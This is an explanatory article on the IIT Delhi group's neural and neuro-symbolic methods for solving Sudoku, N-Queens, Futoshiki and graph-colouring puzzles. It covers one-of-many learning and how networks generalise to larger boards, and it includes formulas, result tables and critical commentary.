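# Mausam's neuro-symbolic research on combinatorial puzzles

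## Mausam's argument for symbols in neural learning, and the puzzles that test it

Mausam, who uses a single name, is a professor of computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi. He has spent much of his career on natural language processing, especially software that extracts facts from text, and on automated planning. More recently he has worked on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks that learn from data with the explicit symbols, rules and search programs of older AI. Part of that work concerns constraint puzzles such as Sudoku. Solving a typed Sudoku grid takes reasoning but almost no perception, and a program can check the answer exactly, so such puzzles are a clean test of how far a network can reason and what help it needs.

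Mausam's main collaborator on the puzzle research is Parag Singla, an associate professor in the same department. Both earned their doctorates at the University of Washington, Singla under Pedro Domingos. Singla helped develop the first open-source implementation of Markov Logic, a formalism that combines logic and probability. He describes neuro-symbolic reasoning as a way to bring domain knowledge and constraints into neural learning, and considers it especially promising when training data are scarce.

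Mausam lists the students and their theses in *Curriculam Vitae of Mausam*. Yatin Nandwani, a doctoral student from 2017 to 2024, wrote on deep learning with constraints on the output. The other four did their work as undergraduates: Deepanshu Jindal on puzzles with more than one solution, Vidit Jain on puzzles of varying size, Rishabh Ranjan on learning constraints without running a solver during training, and Chinmay Mittal on large language models applied to NP-hard problems, which no known method solves quickly in every case.

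### The case for combining the two

Mausam has argued publicly for symbols in neural learning since at least 2019, when he gave a talk called "The Need for Symbols within Deep Learning" at an NVIDIA workshop and again at Amazon Research Day. He lectured on "The Promise of Neuro-Symbolic AI" from December 2020 to August 2022, and on "Neural Models with Symbolic Representations for Perceptuo-Reasoning Tasks" from October 2022 to July 2023. The titles of his later talks include language models. He gave "Large Language Models with External Solvers" in June 2024 and "Traditional AI/ML meets LLMs for Reasoning & Knowledge Tasks" three times in 2025. On *Homepage of Prof. Mausam*, he invites applications from doctoral students interested in symbolic AI with large language models.

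In *Neural Models with Symbolic Representations for Perceptuo-Reasoning Tasks* (2023), presented to an audience in Abu Dhabi, Mausam distinguishes two ways of representing a task. Neural AI uses a brain-like network of computations, and symbolic AI uses an explicit theory in a logical language. Deep networks have transformed perception, he writes, while symbolic representations remain the usual choice for pure reasoning. Neuro-symbolic AI tries to get the benefits of both. In AIhub's *Interview with AAAI Fellow Mausam* (2024), he described a field in which the two kinds of system "interact to complement each other's weaknesses".

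This argument is fairly modest. Its premise about reasoning describes what practitioners were using in 2023, which doesn't imply that a network could never learn to do the same job. The argument also doesn't specify where the symbols should go. A researcher might build them into the network's layout, have the network learn explicit rules, or let it pass the problem to a separate solver. Mausam's group has tried all three, so the claim that symbols help means something rather different from paper to paper.

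He and his co-authors also have a safety reason. *Neural Models for Output-Space Invariance in Combinatorial Problems* (Nandwani, Jain and colleagues, 2022), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, includes an ethics statement about AI in healthcare, law and disaster management. They wrote that systems in these fields must honour the safety and accountability constraints that domain experts set, and that high-level reasoning helps them do so more effectively. They also argued on engineering grounds that if perception and reasoning both run in neural networks, the two share a vocabulary and can improve each other.

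The safety reason is a long-run hope that the paper's experiments don't test. In them, no expert states a constraint. The network has to infer the rules from solved puzzles, and its weights don't show what it inferred in a form that people can read. Even a network that has learned the rules well only makes a correct answer likely. Vaishak Belle and Gary Marcus, two advocates of neuro-symbolic AI, note in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026) that a purely neural system computes probabilities over possible outputs and may produce one that breaks a constraint. They add that writing a rule into the training objective does not guarantee that the trained network obeys it. So where a rule must hold, the safety reason seems to favour stating the rule explicitly and checking it with a program, rather than relying on a network that has learned to reason well.

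### The case for doing without

*The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is the best-known statement of the opposite view. Sutton saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, gained from it for a while, and then lost to general methods that made better use of growing computing power. On this view, a larger network will eventually not need a hand-coded map of which Sudoku cells constrain each other. But the general methods Sutton favours are learning and search, and symbolic solvers use search. His essay is therefore a stronger argument against hand-written rules than against solvers.

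Belle and Marcus reject what they call the "scaling is all you need" hypothesis. They object that neural networks, besides lacking guarantees, need a great deal of data, absorb expert knowledge poorly and perform worse when conditions differ from those in training. Their evidence that language models reason unreliably is dated, since they cite work from 2022 and models have improved a great deal since then. That work came before OpenAI's o1 models and DeepSeek's R1, which spend more computation on working through a problem.

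Their examples of success are more convincing. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a symbolic deduction engine, and in AlphaProof a language model guides a search for proofs that the proof assistant Lean checks. Belle and Marcus call it a nuanced point whether a language model with a Python interpreter counts as neuro-symbolic in the way that one with a logic solver does, and they leave it open, so for now both camps can claim the same system as a success.

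A middle course is to train a network on logic without attaching a symbolic component afterwards. Amit Sharma of Microsoft Research India described one such experiment in *Teaching AI to reason* (2025), an article in IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra. His team generated training text from small causal graphs and from axioms such as "if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C". After training on graphs of up to six nodes, the language model could follow chains of up to eight. The model is an ordinary transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and the symbols appear only in the program that generated its training data. Sharma calls the work very early but is optimistic about it. The Delhi group's puzzles allow tests with much larger increases in size than from six to eight.

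### A small Sudoku as a constraint problem

A 4 by 4 Sudoku is enough to show how this works. The player fills each empty cell with a digit from 1 to 4 so that no digit repeats in any row, column or 2 by 2 box.

```
1 2 | . 4
. . | 1 .
----+----
. 1 | . .
4 . | . 1
```

In technical terms this is a constraint satisfaction problem (CSP), a problem in which each variable must take a value so that every constraint holds. The sixteen cells are the variables. The digits 1 to 4 form the value-set, the set of values a variable can take. One general rule covers all the constraints, and Nandwani and colleagues write it as

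$$\text{Nbr}(c_1, c_2) \rightarrow \text{Neq}(\text{Value}(c_1), \text{Value}(c_2)),$$

which reads: if two cells are neighbours, meaning that they share a row, column or box, then their values differ. The rule mentions neither the size of the grid nor any particular digit. Applied to this grid, it yields one inequality for each pair of neighbouring cells.

The constraint graph has a node for each cell and an edge between any two cells that appear together in a constraint. Each cell here has seven neighbours: three in its row, three in its column and one more in its box. The graph therefore has 16 × 7 / 2 = 56 edges.

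A symbolic solver is a hand-written program that takes the explicit constraints and searches for an assignment that satisfies them. It can keep a list of the digits still possible for each empty cell. The third cell of the top row shares that row with 1, 2 and 4, so it must be 3. The second cell of the bottom row has 4 and 1 in its row and 2 and 1 in its column, so it must also be 3. That leaves only 4 for the second cell of the second row, and the rest of the grid follows the same way.

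Suppose the 2 in the top row is erased. Simple elimination no longer finishes the puzzle, so the solver guesses a digit for some cell and continues. If the guess leaves another cell with no possible digit, the solver goes back and tries a different digit. With only six clues, the puzzle has two solutions, one with a 2 in the erased cell and one with a 3, and the solver returns whichever it reaches first.

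The best solvers of this kind handle far larger problems than neural methods can, and Nandwani and colleagues say they are not trying to compete with them. But these solvers need somebody to write down the constraints, and the Delhi group began with problems where nobody has.

### How a network learns to fill the grid

Some neural systems do receive the rules. NeuroSAT, a 2019 network, takes as input a logical formula that states every constraint, and has to learn only how to search for a solution. The networks in the 2022 paper, by contrast, are trained on partly filled puzzles, the completed versions and a constraint graph, which shows which cells are connected but not what the connection means. Where the order of the values matters, as in puzzles with "less than" signs, the network also gets a second graph that relates the values. The networks have to learn both that connected cells must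 differ and how to use that fact.

The starting point for these models is the Recurrent Relational Network (RRN), which Rasmus Berg Palm, Ulrich Paquet and Ole Winther introduced in 2018. It is a graph neural network (GNN), a network that computes on a graph by passing learned messages between neighbouring nodes. Each cell $j$ has a hidden state $h_t(j)$, a list of numbers that changes from step to step, and a fixed input $u(j)$ that encodes its given digit or marks it as blank. At step $t$, every cell $i$ sends each neighbour $j$ the message

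$$m_t(i,j) = f(h_t(i), h_t(j)).$$

Cell $j$ then combines its incoming messages into a single summary $M_t(j)$ and updates its state:

$$h_{t+1}(j) = g(h_t(j), M_t(j), u(j)).$$

Both $f$ and $g$ are small neural networks with learned weights. The RRN uses the same $f$ and $g$ at every step and everywhere in the grid. In the models of Nandwani and colleagues, each hidden state has 96 numbers, and the main message passing runs for 32 steps.

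The RRN turns each cell's final state into a probability for each digit and picks the most probable one. During training, it makes a prediction after every step, and each prediction is compared with the stored solution. Penalising errors at the early steps as well as the last encourages the network to learn a procedure that settles on an answer. However, a network with four outputs cannot represent a fifth digit, so a plain RRN cannot handle puzzles with more values than it saw in training. Jain tried to remove this limit through work on value-set invariance.

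In the example grid, the third cell of the top row receives messages from cells holding 1, 2 and 4 at the first step, which is enough to identify it as 3. The second cell of the second row takes longer, at least by simple elimination, because its value depends on another cell that starts out blank. Any two cells in the grid are at most two edges apart, so information can cross the board in two of the 32 steps. The remaining steps leave room for chains of deductions. A trained RRN may not eliminate candidates the way a careful human player does, since it is trained only to produce the right digits.

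Such a network starts with some of the puzzle's structure. A 4 by 4 grid has 120 pairs of cells, and the graph picks out the 56 that matter. Reusing $f$ on every edge is also a large hint, because the network applies whatever it learns about one pair of neighbours to all of them, much as the written rule does. An RRN that solves Sudoku is therefore evidence that a network can learn what a constraint means and how to reason with it, but not that it can do so without symbolic structure, since a person supplied some in the graph.

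The Neural Logic Machine (NLM), which Honghua Dong and colleagues published in 2019, comes closer to learning rules in the ordinary sense. It starts from basic relations between objects, and each layer builds new relations out of earlier ones, roughly as a chain of if-then rules would. Such rules apply to objects in general, so in principle they carry over to puzzles of another size. Learning them takes a lot of memory, though. When each possible pairing of a cell and a digit counts as an object, a 9 by 9 Sudoku has 729 objects and more than half a million pairs of objects to relate. Nandwani and colleagues, who used the NLM as their baseline, found that if it had more than 14 layers, they could not fit even one 9 by 9 training puzzle into the 12 gigabytes of memory on their graphics cards.

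They score the networks in two ways. Pointwise accuracy is the share of individual variables that a network sets correctly, and board accuracy is the share of puzzles it solves completely. The two scores can differ widely. One of the models in the 2022 paper, tested on 9 by 9 boards like those it had trained on, got 98.5 per cent of cells right and solved 92.8 per cent of boards. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have solved only about 30 per cent of boards. The errors evidently cluster, with about a fifth of the cells wrong on an average failed board. Board accuracy is the more relevant measure for an argument about honouring constraints, since a grid with one wrong digit breaks the rules.

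Board accuracy also counts any answer that satisfies the constraints as correct, even if it differs from the stored solution. During training, however, the RRN's answer is compared only with the stored solution. If the 2 is erased from the small puzzle and the network fills in the valid grid that isn't stored, the training program marks eight cells wrong in a correct answer. Jindal's thesis addressed this mismatch under the name one-of-many learning.

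## Training a network when a puzzle has several correct solutions

The published RRN learned from Sudokus with only one solution. In *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces*, Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues (2020) tested it on Sudokus with several. It solved fewer than 25 per cent of these, even though any valid grid counted as correct, compared with 96 per cent of single-solution puzzles.

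A Sudoku needs at least 17 clues to have just one solution. A 16-clue puzzle can have as many as 10,000 solutions, and two of those solutions can differ in 61 of the 81 cells. Nandwani and colleagues call this "solution multiplicity". Their ICLR 2021 paper defines the resulting learning task and compares several ways of training for it.

In one-of-many learning (1oML), each training example pairs a puzzle $x$ with a set $Y_x$ of correct solutions, which may be incomplete. If $\mathcal{Y}_x$ is the full set, the goal is to learn a function $f$ such that

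$$f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}_x$$

for every puzzle, including new ones. The network has to produce one correct solution, and it doesn't matter which. In multi-label learning, by contrast, a network must find every correct label, and in partial-label learning only one of the listed labels is right.

Without written rules, the training program cannot check whether a grid is valid, so it treats a correct solution missing from $Y_x$ as an error.

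### Why training on every solution fails

The obvious approach is to add up the loss over all the listed solutions:

$$L(\Theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{y_{ij} \in Y_{x_i}} \ell(\hat{y}_i, y_{ij}).$$

Here $\Theta$ is the network's weights, $m$ is the number of puzzles and $\hat{y}_i$ is the network's answer to puzzle $i$. The loss $\ell$ is cross-entropy, which adds up, over all cells, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the target's value in that cell.

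The paper illustrates the problem with a puzzle of two cells, each holding 0 or 1, whose correct solutions are (0,1) and (1,0). Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to 0 in the first cell. For this cell, the first solution adds $-\log p$ to the loss and the second adds $-\log(1-p)$. Their sum is lowest at $p = 0.5$, and the same holds for the second cell. Since the network predicts each cell independently, the wrong answers (0,0) and (1,1) are then as likely as the right ones. A network that was nearly certain of (0,1) would answer correctly but have a large loss, because the loss also penalizes it for giving (1,0) a low probability.

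The same thing happens in the 4 by 4 Sudoku with the 2 erased. Training on both solutions pushes the network towards giving 2 and 3 equal probability in the eight cells where the solutions differ. If it chose between them at random in each cell, only 2 of the 256 possible fillings would be valid.

Daimi (2026) proved in *Proximal Targets* why storing a single solution per puzzle doesn't solve the problem. If the clues don't indicate which solution the dataset holds, the network does best on a new puzzle by spreading its probability over all the solutions, cell by cell. Enlarging the network doesn't remove the resulting loss. In Daimi's experiments, a network with one stored solution per puzzle solved 2.5 per cent of Sudokus with 2 to 64 solutions, and a network four times as large solved 2.4 per cent.

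Another option, CC-Loss, rewards the network for the total probability it gives to the listed solutions. Nandwani and colleagues write that it has the same flaw when a network predicts each cell independently. That seems too harsh, at least for the two-cell puzzle, where the total reaches its maximum of 1 when the network commits to either correct answer. Even odds are only a point where the gradient vanishes. CC-Loss does cause numerical problems, because an untrained network gives any particular 9 by 9 grid a probability of about $9^{-81}$, or $5 \times 10^{-78}$. Nandwani and colleagues had to rearrange the calculation to keep it stable.

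### Choosing one solution to train on

Their own remedy is to give each listed solution a weight:

$$L_w(\Theta, w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,\ell(\hat{y}_i, y_{ij}), \qquad w_{ij} \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1.$$

For each puzzle, one solution has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. Unlike a stored target, the solution with weight 1 can change during training. In the two-cell puzzle, putting the weight on (0,1) lets the network reduce its loss to zero by predicting only that answer.

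MinLoss is the simplest way to set the weights. At each training step, the program computes the loss against every listed solution and updates the network towards the solution with the lowest loss. If the network starts with a slight lean towards one solution, training strengthens that lean.

MinLoss can also reinforce a bad early choice. The paper illustrates this with ten examples, each a single number $x$ with 0 or 1 as the output. Only 1 is correct for the five examples at $x = 1$ and the one at $x = -2$, while either output is correct for the four at $x = -1$. Predicting 1 everywhere would get all ten right. Suppose a logistic regression starts with its boundary at 0 and predicts 1 to the right of it. At $x = -1$ it gives 0 a slightly higher probability, so MinLoss chooses 0 as the target for those four examples. Training on the example at $-2$ moves the boundary left, but the four targets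 of 0 stop it at $-0.55$. The model then gives output 1 a probability of only about a third at $x = -1$, so MinLoss keeps choosing 0 there, and the example at $-2$ stays wrong.

I-ExplR, which an anonymous reviewer suggested, picks a solution at random, with probabilities based on the network's current predictions. In the ten-example case, it would at first choose 1 for the four ambiguous examples nearly half the time, so the boundary could move past them.

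SelectR trains a second network to make the choice, using reinforcement learning. For each puzzle it works as follows:

1. An older copy of the prediction network solves the puzzle.
2. The selection network compares that answer with each listed solution and assigns the solutions probabilities.
3. The current prediction network solves the puzzle too. Each listed solution earns a reward equal to the number of cells in which it matches this new answer.
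4. The program updates both networks together. The selection network shifts probability towards solutions with high rewards, and the prediction network reduces its average loss over the solutions, weighted by the selection probabilities.

The program refreshes the older copy at intervals. It also pre-trains both networks separately. For the prediction network, it pre-trains either with MinLoss or only on single-solution puzzles, whichever works better on validation data.

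The reward is a little odd because it is highest for the solution nearest the current answer, which is roughly what MinLoss would pick anyway. The researchers accept that the selection network will eventually learn to make that choice. They expect the benefit to come early in training, and offer as preliminary evidence that in the first batches the network's most probable solution differed from the nearest one for 3 to 10 per cent of training puzzles. SelectR also depends on the selection network concentrating its probability on one solution. While the probabilities remain spread out, the prediction network is again training on a blend of solutions.

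### The experiments

Nandwani and colleagues tested the methods on three puzzles. In N-Queens, the player completes an $N$ by $N$ board with $N$ queens so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. The networks were trained on 10 by 10 boards and tested on 11 by 11 boards with five queens already in place. Futoshiki is a number grid with no repeats in any row or column and "less than" signs between some cells. The training grids were 5 by 5 and the test grids were 6 by 6. The researchers used NLMs for both of these puzzles. For Sudoku, they used an RRN and kept the grids at 9 by 9 for both training and testing.

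For Sudoku, the researchers took 17-clue puzzles, removed one clue and added other digits back, keeping more than one solution. They discarded puzzles with more than 50 solutions. Half of the 20,000 training puzzles had several solutions, about 14 on average, but the training set listed at most five for each.

The three baselines were Naïve, which sums the loss over every listed solution; Random, which fixes one arbitrary solution per puzzle; and Unique, which drops all multi-solution puzzles from training. The table gives the percentage of multi-solution test puzzles that each method solved completely, averaged over three random seeds.

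| Training method | N-Queens | Futoshiki | Sudoku |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Naïve | 55.34 | 14.99 | 9.13 |
| Random | 61.13 | 14.22 | 13.65 |
| Unique | 66.85 | 19.13 | 66.39 |
| CC-Loss | 75.76 | 69.30 | 76.58 |
| MinLoss | 77.22 | 70.35 | 76.93 |
| I-ExplR | 79.46 | 70.88 | 80.19 |
| SelectR | 79.68 | 71.57 | 81.73 |

Unique, which discards the multi-solution puzzles, worked better than training on them naïvely, by 57 points on Sudoku. SelectR improved on Unique by a further 15 points on Sudoku, and was almost as accurate as Unique on single-solution Sudokus, at 88.7 per cent against 89.2.

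The Unique result also makes the published RRN's failure look less fundamental. On this test set, the published RRN solved 24.5 per cent of the multi-solution Sudokus and the Unique network solved 66.4 per cent. Both had trained only on single-solution puzzles, and Unique had trained on far fewer. The authors attribute the difference to when training stopped. They say the published network had overfitted to single-solution puzzles, whereas they chose Unique's stopping point using a validation set with both single-solution and multi-solution puzzles. Almost three-quarters of the improvement from the published RRN to SelectR therefore came without a new way of handling multiple solutions.

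MinLoss achieves 69 per cent of SelectR's gain over Unique on Sudoku, 81 per cent on N-Queens and 98 per cent on Futoshiki. SelectR beat MinLoss with every seed on every puzzle, but its average lead over all test puzzles was only 1.2 to 2.6 points. I-ExplR, the reviewer's simpler idea, may be just as good as SelectR. SelectR leads it by 1.5 points on multi-solution Sudokus, but the standard errors are 2.0 points for SelectR and 1.5 for I-ExplR.

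### Why a solver finds these puzzles easier

On Sudoku, all the networks did worse as the number of solutions rose, though SelectR held up best. This may be partly because puzzles with more solutions have fewer clues and so more cells to fill. Extra solutions usually make a puzzle easier for a conventional solver, because more of its guesses can lead to a valid grid. The RRN instead chooses all its final digits at once, so neighbouring cells can get digits from different solutions.

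Nandwani and colleagues proposed combining SelectR with a symbolic solver. Defresne, Barbe and Schiex (2023) later trained a network to output explicit constraints and used an exact solver to search for solutions, as they described in *Scalable Coupling of Deep Learning with Logical Reasoning*. After training on 1,000 grids from the Delhi group's multi-solution data, their system solved all 256 test grids. A later version, which Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025) described in *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, needed only 100 training grids.

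Daimi used a solver during training instead. The network repeatedly improves a draft grid, and the solver searches for a valid grid by trying the draft's digits first. The valid grid it finds becomes the next training target. The finished network works without the solver and solved 93.8 per cent of Sudokus with more than 10,000 solutions. The same network solved none of them when it was trained on one stored solution per puzzle. Neural networks in general can evidently handle puzzles with many solutions, provided that the training target suits the network's current draft.

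### Later tests of MinLoss

When trained using MinLoss with complete lists of solutions, Daimi's network solved 98.3 per cent of Sudokus with 2 to 64 solutions. Much of the improvement over MinLoss's original 76.9 per cent may come from a different network and from 500,000 training puzzles instead of 20,000. Still, a score that high leaves little room for SelectR to do better, though Daimi's comparison does not include it.

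Daimi's own method trains each step towards the solution nearest the network's input draft, whereas MinLoss uses the solution nearest its output draft. This raised accuracy only to 98.8 per cent, but it made the answers much more varied. Twenty runs from random starting grids found an average of 53.6 per cent of a puzzle's solutions, against 14.7 per cent with MinLoss. Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, seek variety by adding random steps to the network's computation. *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) reports both high variety and 99.5 per cent accuracy from a single attempt at 10 by 10 N-Queens. Variety is useful to someone who wants alternatives, but 1oML requires only one correct answer.

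Incomplete lists are a more serious problem for 1oML. When Daimi kept just one randomly chosen solution per training puzzle, the network solved 6.1 per cent of multi-solution Sudokus. With two it solved 27.7 per cent, and with five 75.9 per cent. On the Delhi group's benchmark, which lists at most five solutions per puzzle, Daimi's method reached 89.3 per cent. Adding a program that checks whether a draft obeys the rules raised this to 99.0 per cent, but such a program contains the puzzle's rules, and 1oML is meant for problems whose rules nobody has written down.

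The original experiments also relied on the rules, because Nandwani and colleagues used a conventional Sudoku solver to list the solutions for their training set. In *Exploiting Structure in the Target (Output) Space for Improved Reasoning and Explainability*, Singla presented 1oML as part of the effort to bring symbolic reasoning into neural networks, but the method adds no rule or solver to the trained network. The main symbolic contribution comes when the solver prepares the training data. Someone who has only records of past solutions, perhaps one for each problem, could not choose between targets.

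Choosing a good target also doesn't ensure that a network learns the rules. Daimi grouped 10 by 10 N-Queens solutions into families, each made up of rotations and reflections of the same solution, and kept some families out of training. The network solved 99.9 per cent of puzzles from families used in training and 2.7 per cent from the others. With MinLoss, the figures were 96.3 and 11.0 per cent. Daimi's network receives the position of each square but no map of which squares constrain each other.

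Networks with such a map have done better on unfamiliar boards. The NLM in the Delhi experiments receives the row, column and diagonal relations as input, and with SelectR it solved about 80 per cent of boards one size larger than those in training. In *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026), Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues used the MinLoss rule to train a graph network in which every row, column and diagonal is a node connected to its squares. After training on 10 by 10 boards, their best configuration solved an average of 63 per cent of 16 by 16 boards. The scores are not directly comparable, because the tests differ in how many queens are already in place, but they suggest that the map matters more than the choice of target when a network has to solve boards unlike those it trained on.

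## Solving larger puzzles than those seen in training

An RRN trained on 9 by 9 Sudokus cannot solve a 12 by 12 one, although a person who had learned on the smaller boards usually could. The network has only nine outputs per cell and no encoding for a clue of 10. Extra cells are much less of a problem, because the RRN uses the same message function on every edge. In their ICLR 2022 paper, Nandwani and colleagues tried to make the network handle extra values as well, partly because training data for large puzzles can be hard to generate.

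### What carries over to a bigger board

To define when puzzles of different sizes are the same kind of puzzle, they use a lifted CSP, which states the rules without listing any particular variables or values:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = \langle \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{C} \rangle.$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is a set of predicates about variables, $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of relations between values, and $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of constraints built from both. For Sudoku, $\mathcal{P}$ contains only Nbr, $\mathcal{R}$ contains only Neq, and $\mathcal{C}$ contains only the rule that neighbouring cells have different values. Adding 81 cells, nine digits and a list of neighbours gives a ground CSP, in this case ordinary Sudoku. Using 256 cells and 16 digits instead gives 16 by 16 Sudoku.

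Value-set invariance means that a network trained on puzzles with $k$ values from one ground CSP can solve puzzles with $k'$ values from another ground CSP of the same lifted CSP.

The network receives solved puzzles, the constraint graph and the graph that relates the values (the relation graph), but never $\mathcal{C}$. For a larger test board, it also gets the larger graphs. These help a lot, because a cell in a 16 by 16 Sudoku has 39 neighbours instead of 20, and the network doesn't have to work out which cells they are.

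### One node for every possible answer

The binarized model splits each cell into yes/no nodes. In the 4 by 4 grid, the blank third cell of the top row becomes four nodes: "this cell is 1", "this cell is 2" and so on. An edge joins "this cell is 3" to "that cell is 3" if the two cells are neighbours. Other edges join the nodes of the same cell. Each type of edge has its own message function.

Every node starts with one of three learned embeddings (lists of numbers), which stand for yes, no and unknown. A cell with a clue of 1 starts with "yes" at its first node and "no" at the other three. A blank cell starts with "unknown" at all four. After the message passing, each node outputs a probability of yes, and the model gives the cell the value whose node has the highest probability. None of this depends on which digit a node stands for or on how many digits there are, so a larger board changes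 only the size of the graph.

The design follows a standard way of translating constraint problems into true-or-false formulas. Nandwani and colleagues also tried a more compact translation, with one node for each binary digit of a value. A cell in a 16 by 16 grid would need four nodes instead of 16, but this version failed to generalise to new sizes.

### One node for every value

The multi-valued model keeps a single node for each cell and adds one node for each value. It needs a separate embedding for every value, including values that never appear in the training puzzles. For Sudoku, where the largest test board was 16 by 16, it works as follows:

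1. The model stores 16 value embeddings.
2. For each 9 by 9 training puzzle, the program picks nine of the 16 at random and assigns them to the digits in random order. The digit 3 might get embedding 14 in one puzzle and embedding 6 in the next.
3. One round of messages over the relation graph adjusts the nine embeddings to reflect how the values relate.
4. A filled cell starts with its value's embedding and has an edge to that value's node. A blank cell starts with the average of the nine embeddings and has edges to all nine value nodes.
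5. After the main message passing, the model scores each cell against each value node and picks the best match.

An extra penalty during training discourages similar embeddings. On a 16 by 16 board, the model uses all 16 embeddings. Selecting embeddings at random works for Sudoku because the digits are interchangeable. For example, swapping every 3 with every 7 in a solved grid leaves a valid grid. In Futoshiki, the order of the digits matters, so the relation graph has to supply it.

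This approach requires knowing the largest test size before training starts, which Nandwani and colleagues consider a benign assumption for most practical uses. A more serious problem is that the model never sees more than nine of its 16 embeddings together until the test, and there are 11,440 ways to choose those nine. To measure the effect, they trained models on 6 by 6 Futoshiki boards and tested them on 7 by 7 boards. A model with 12 embeddings solved 90.18 per cent of the larger boards, while one with only seven solved 97.82 per cent, about as many as the binarized model.

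In return, the multi-valued model needs far less memory. The binarized model has 729 nodes for a 9 by 9 Sudoku and 15,625 for a 25 by 25 one (the paper's figure of 25,625 is a misprint). The multi-valued model's main graph has 650 nodes at 25 by 25, one for each of the 625 cells and one for each of the 25 values. At that size the binarized graph has 687,500 edges, while the multi-valued graph has fewer than 30,000 on the boards used in the tests.

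### How well the two models scale

The experiments used Futoshiki, Sudoku and graph colouring, in which the solver colours the remaining nodes of a partly coloured graph so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. The table shows board accuracy, in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Puzzle and training size | Test size | Share left blank | Binarized | Multi-valued |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
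| Futoshiki, 6 by 6 | 6 by 6 | 28–70 | 99.86 | 99.62 |
| | 9 by 9 | 30–70 | 89.39 | 54.85 |
| | 12 by 12 | 30–65 | 68.15 | 11.97 |
| Graph colouring, 4 colours | 5 colours | 28–70 | 96.69 | 97.72 |
| | 6 colours | 28–70 | 95.70 | 94.03 |
| | 7 colours | 28–70 | 94.35 | 72.21 |
| Sudoku, 9 by 9 | 9 by 9 | 58–79 | 99.13 | 92.78 |
| | 10 by 10 | 30–62 | 99.91 | 99.65 |
| | 12 by 12 | 30–58 | 99.63 | 88.30 |
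| | 15 by 15 | 30–57 | 63.05 | 29.33 |
| | 16 by 16 | 30–58 | 27.31 | 19.70 |

The binarized model generalises better on most of these tests. The paper's most impressive result is on Futoshiki, where the binarized model trained only on 6 by 6 boards and solved about two-thirds of 12 by 12 boards. The NLM baseline could not train on Sudoku. On 10 by 10 Futoshiki, a 30-layer NLM solved 55.94 per cent of boards, compared with 83.48 per cent for the binarized model and 38.51 per cent for the multi-valued model.

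The graph-colouring scores come with two caveats. The 7-colour test graphs had at most 80 nodes, while the training graphs had up to 120, so only the number of colours grew. The training program also checked the network's colouring and, if it was valid, accepted it in place of the stored one. This is 1oML with every solution available, but the check again relies on the puzzle's rule.

The Sudoku scores are harder to interpret because the larger boards had fewer blanks. Puzzles with a unique solution become harder to find as boards grow, so Nandwani and colleagues left more cells filled in. The 9 by 9 test puzzles had 47 to 64 blank cells and the 10 by 10 puzzles had 30 to 62, which helps explain why both models did better at 10 by 10 than at 9 by 9, the size they had trained on. The near-perfect score at 12 by 12 is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks.

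Three training runs are also too few to give reliable results on the largest boards. At 15 by 15, the binarized model's mean was 63.05, with a standard deviation of 45.71 points. That is possible only if one run solved about a tenth of the boards and the other two solved more than three-quarters. Training on small boards apparently produced a procedure that scaled in two runs but not in the third, even though the runs' 9 by 9 scores were nearly the same (their standard deviation was 0.14). At 16 by 16, the standard deviations were 23.81 points for the binarized model and 14.03 for the multi-valued one, so the binarized model's lead of under eight points is very weak evidence that it is better.

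Board accuracy falls partly because larger boards have more cells to get right. A network that gets each cell right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would complete only about 8 per cent of 256-cell boards. In practice errors cluster on certain boards, as they do at 9 by 9, which leaves more boards fully correct than independent errors would. The multi-valued model got 96.30 per cent of cells right at 16 by 16 and still solved nearly a fifth of the boards.

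To test whether the multi-valued model could handle large boards, the researchers trained it further on 8,000 Sudokus of size 24 by 24. It then solved 90.39 per cent of 16 by 16 boards, 54.57 per cent of 24 by 24 boards and 43.77 per cent of 25 by 25 boards. The researchers conclude that its earlier failures came from the difficulty of training spare embeddings, not from a lack of capacity. That seems right, but the 16 by 16 boards are smaller than those used in the further training, and the 25 by 25 boards have only one more value.

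The binarized model's graph was too big for the researchers to run the same extra training on their graphics cards. Without that training, the model solved no 24 by 24 or 25 by 25 boards and got fewer than 8 per cent of cells right. At least half the cells on those boards were clues, so the model failed even to copy most of the clues into its answer.

No theorem guarantees that a graph network will keep working as neighbourhoods grow. Nandwani and colleagues cite a proof by Gilad Yehudai and colleagues that training can produce a network that fits small graphs but fails on graphs with unfamiliar local structure. They suspect that reusing the same weights at every step makes this failure less likely, but leave the question to future work.

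### Why not use a solver?

A SAT solver, which searches for a way to make a true-or-false formula true, would be the usual tool for such puzzles. The researchers reply that their main motivation is scientific, to find out how far neural reasoners can generalise across value-sets. They also say that a neural solver is differentiable, so it can be trained together with a network that reads the puzzle from an image, and that neural models can tolerate noisy data. They think other neural SAT solvers would be a fairer comparison. Among such solvers, CircuitSAT coloured only 27 per cent of graphs with 6 to 10 nodes and NeuroSAT coloured none. The smallest graphs in the Delhi experiments had 40 nodes.

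The scientific reason is good, but this paper gives little support to the others because its puzzles contain neither images nor noise. The comparison with CircuitSAT is also loose, because that network was trained on general logical formulas, while the Delhi models were trained specifically on colouring.

The reply doesn't address a simpler method. Given the constraint graph, a short program could search solved Sudokus, find that neighbouring cells never hold the same value, and pass that rule to a solver. This would work for puzzles of any size the solver could handle. Learning the rule inside a neural network makes more sense when the rule is too complicated to find this way, or when nobody can supply the graph.

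### Small recurrent networks since 2025

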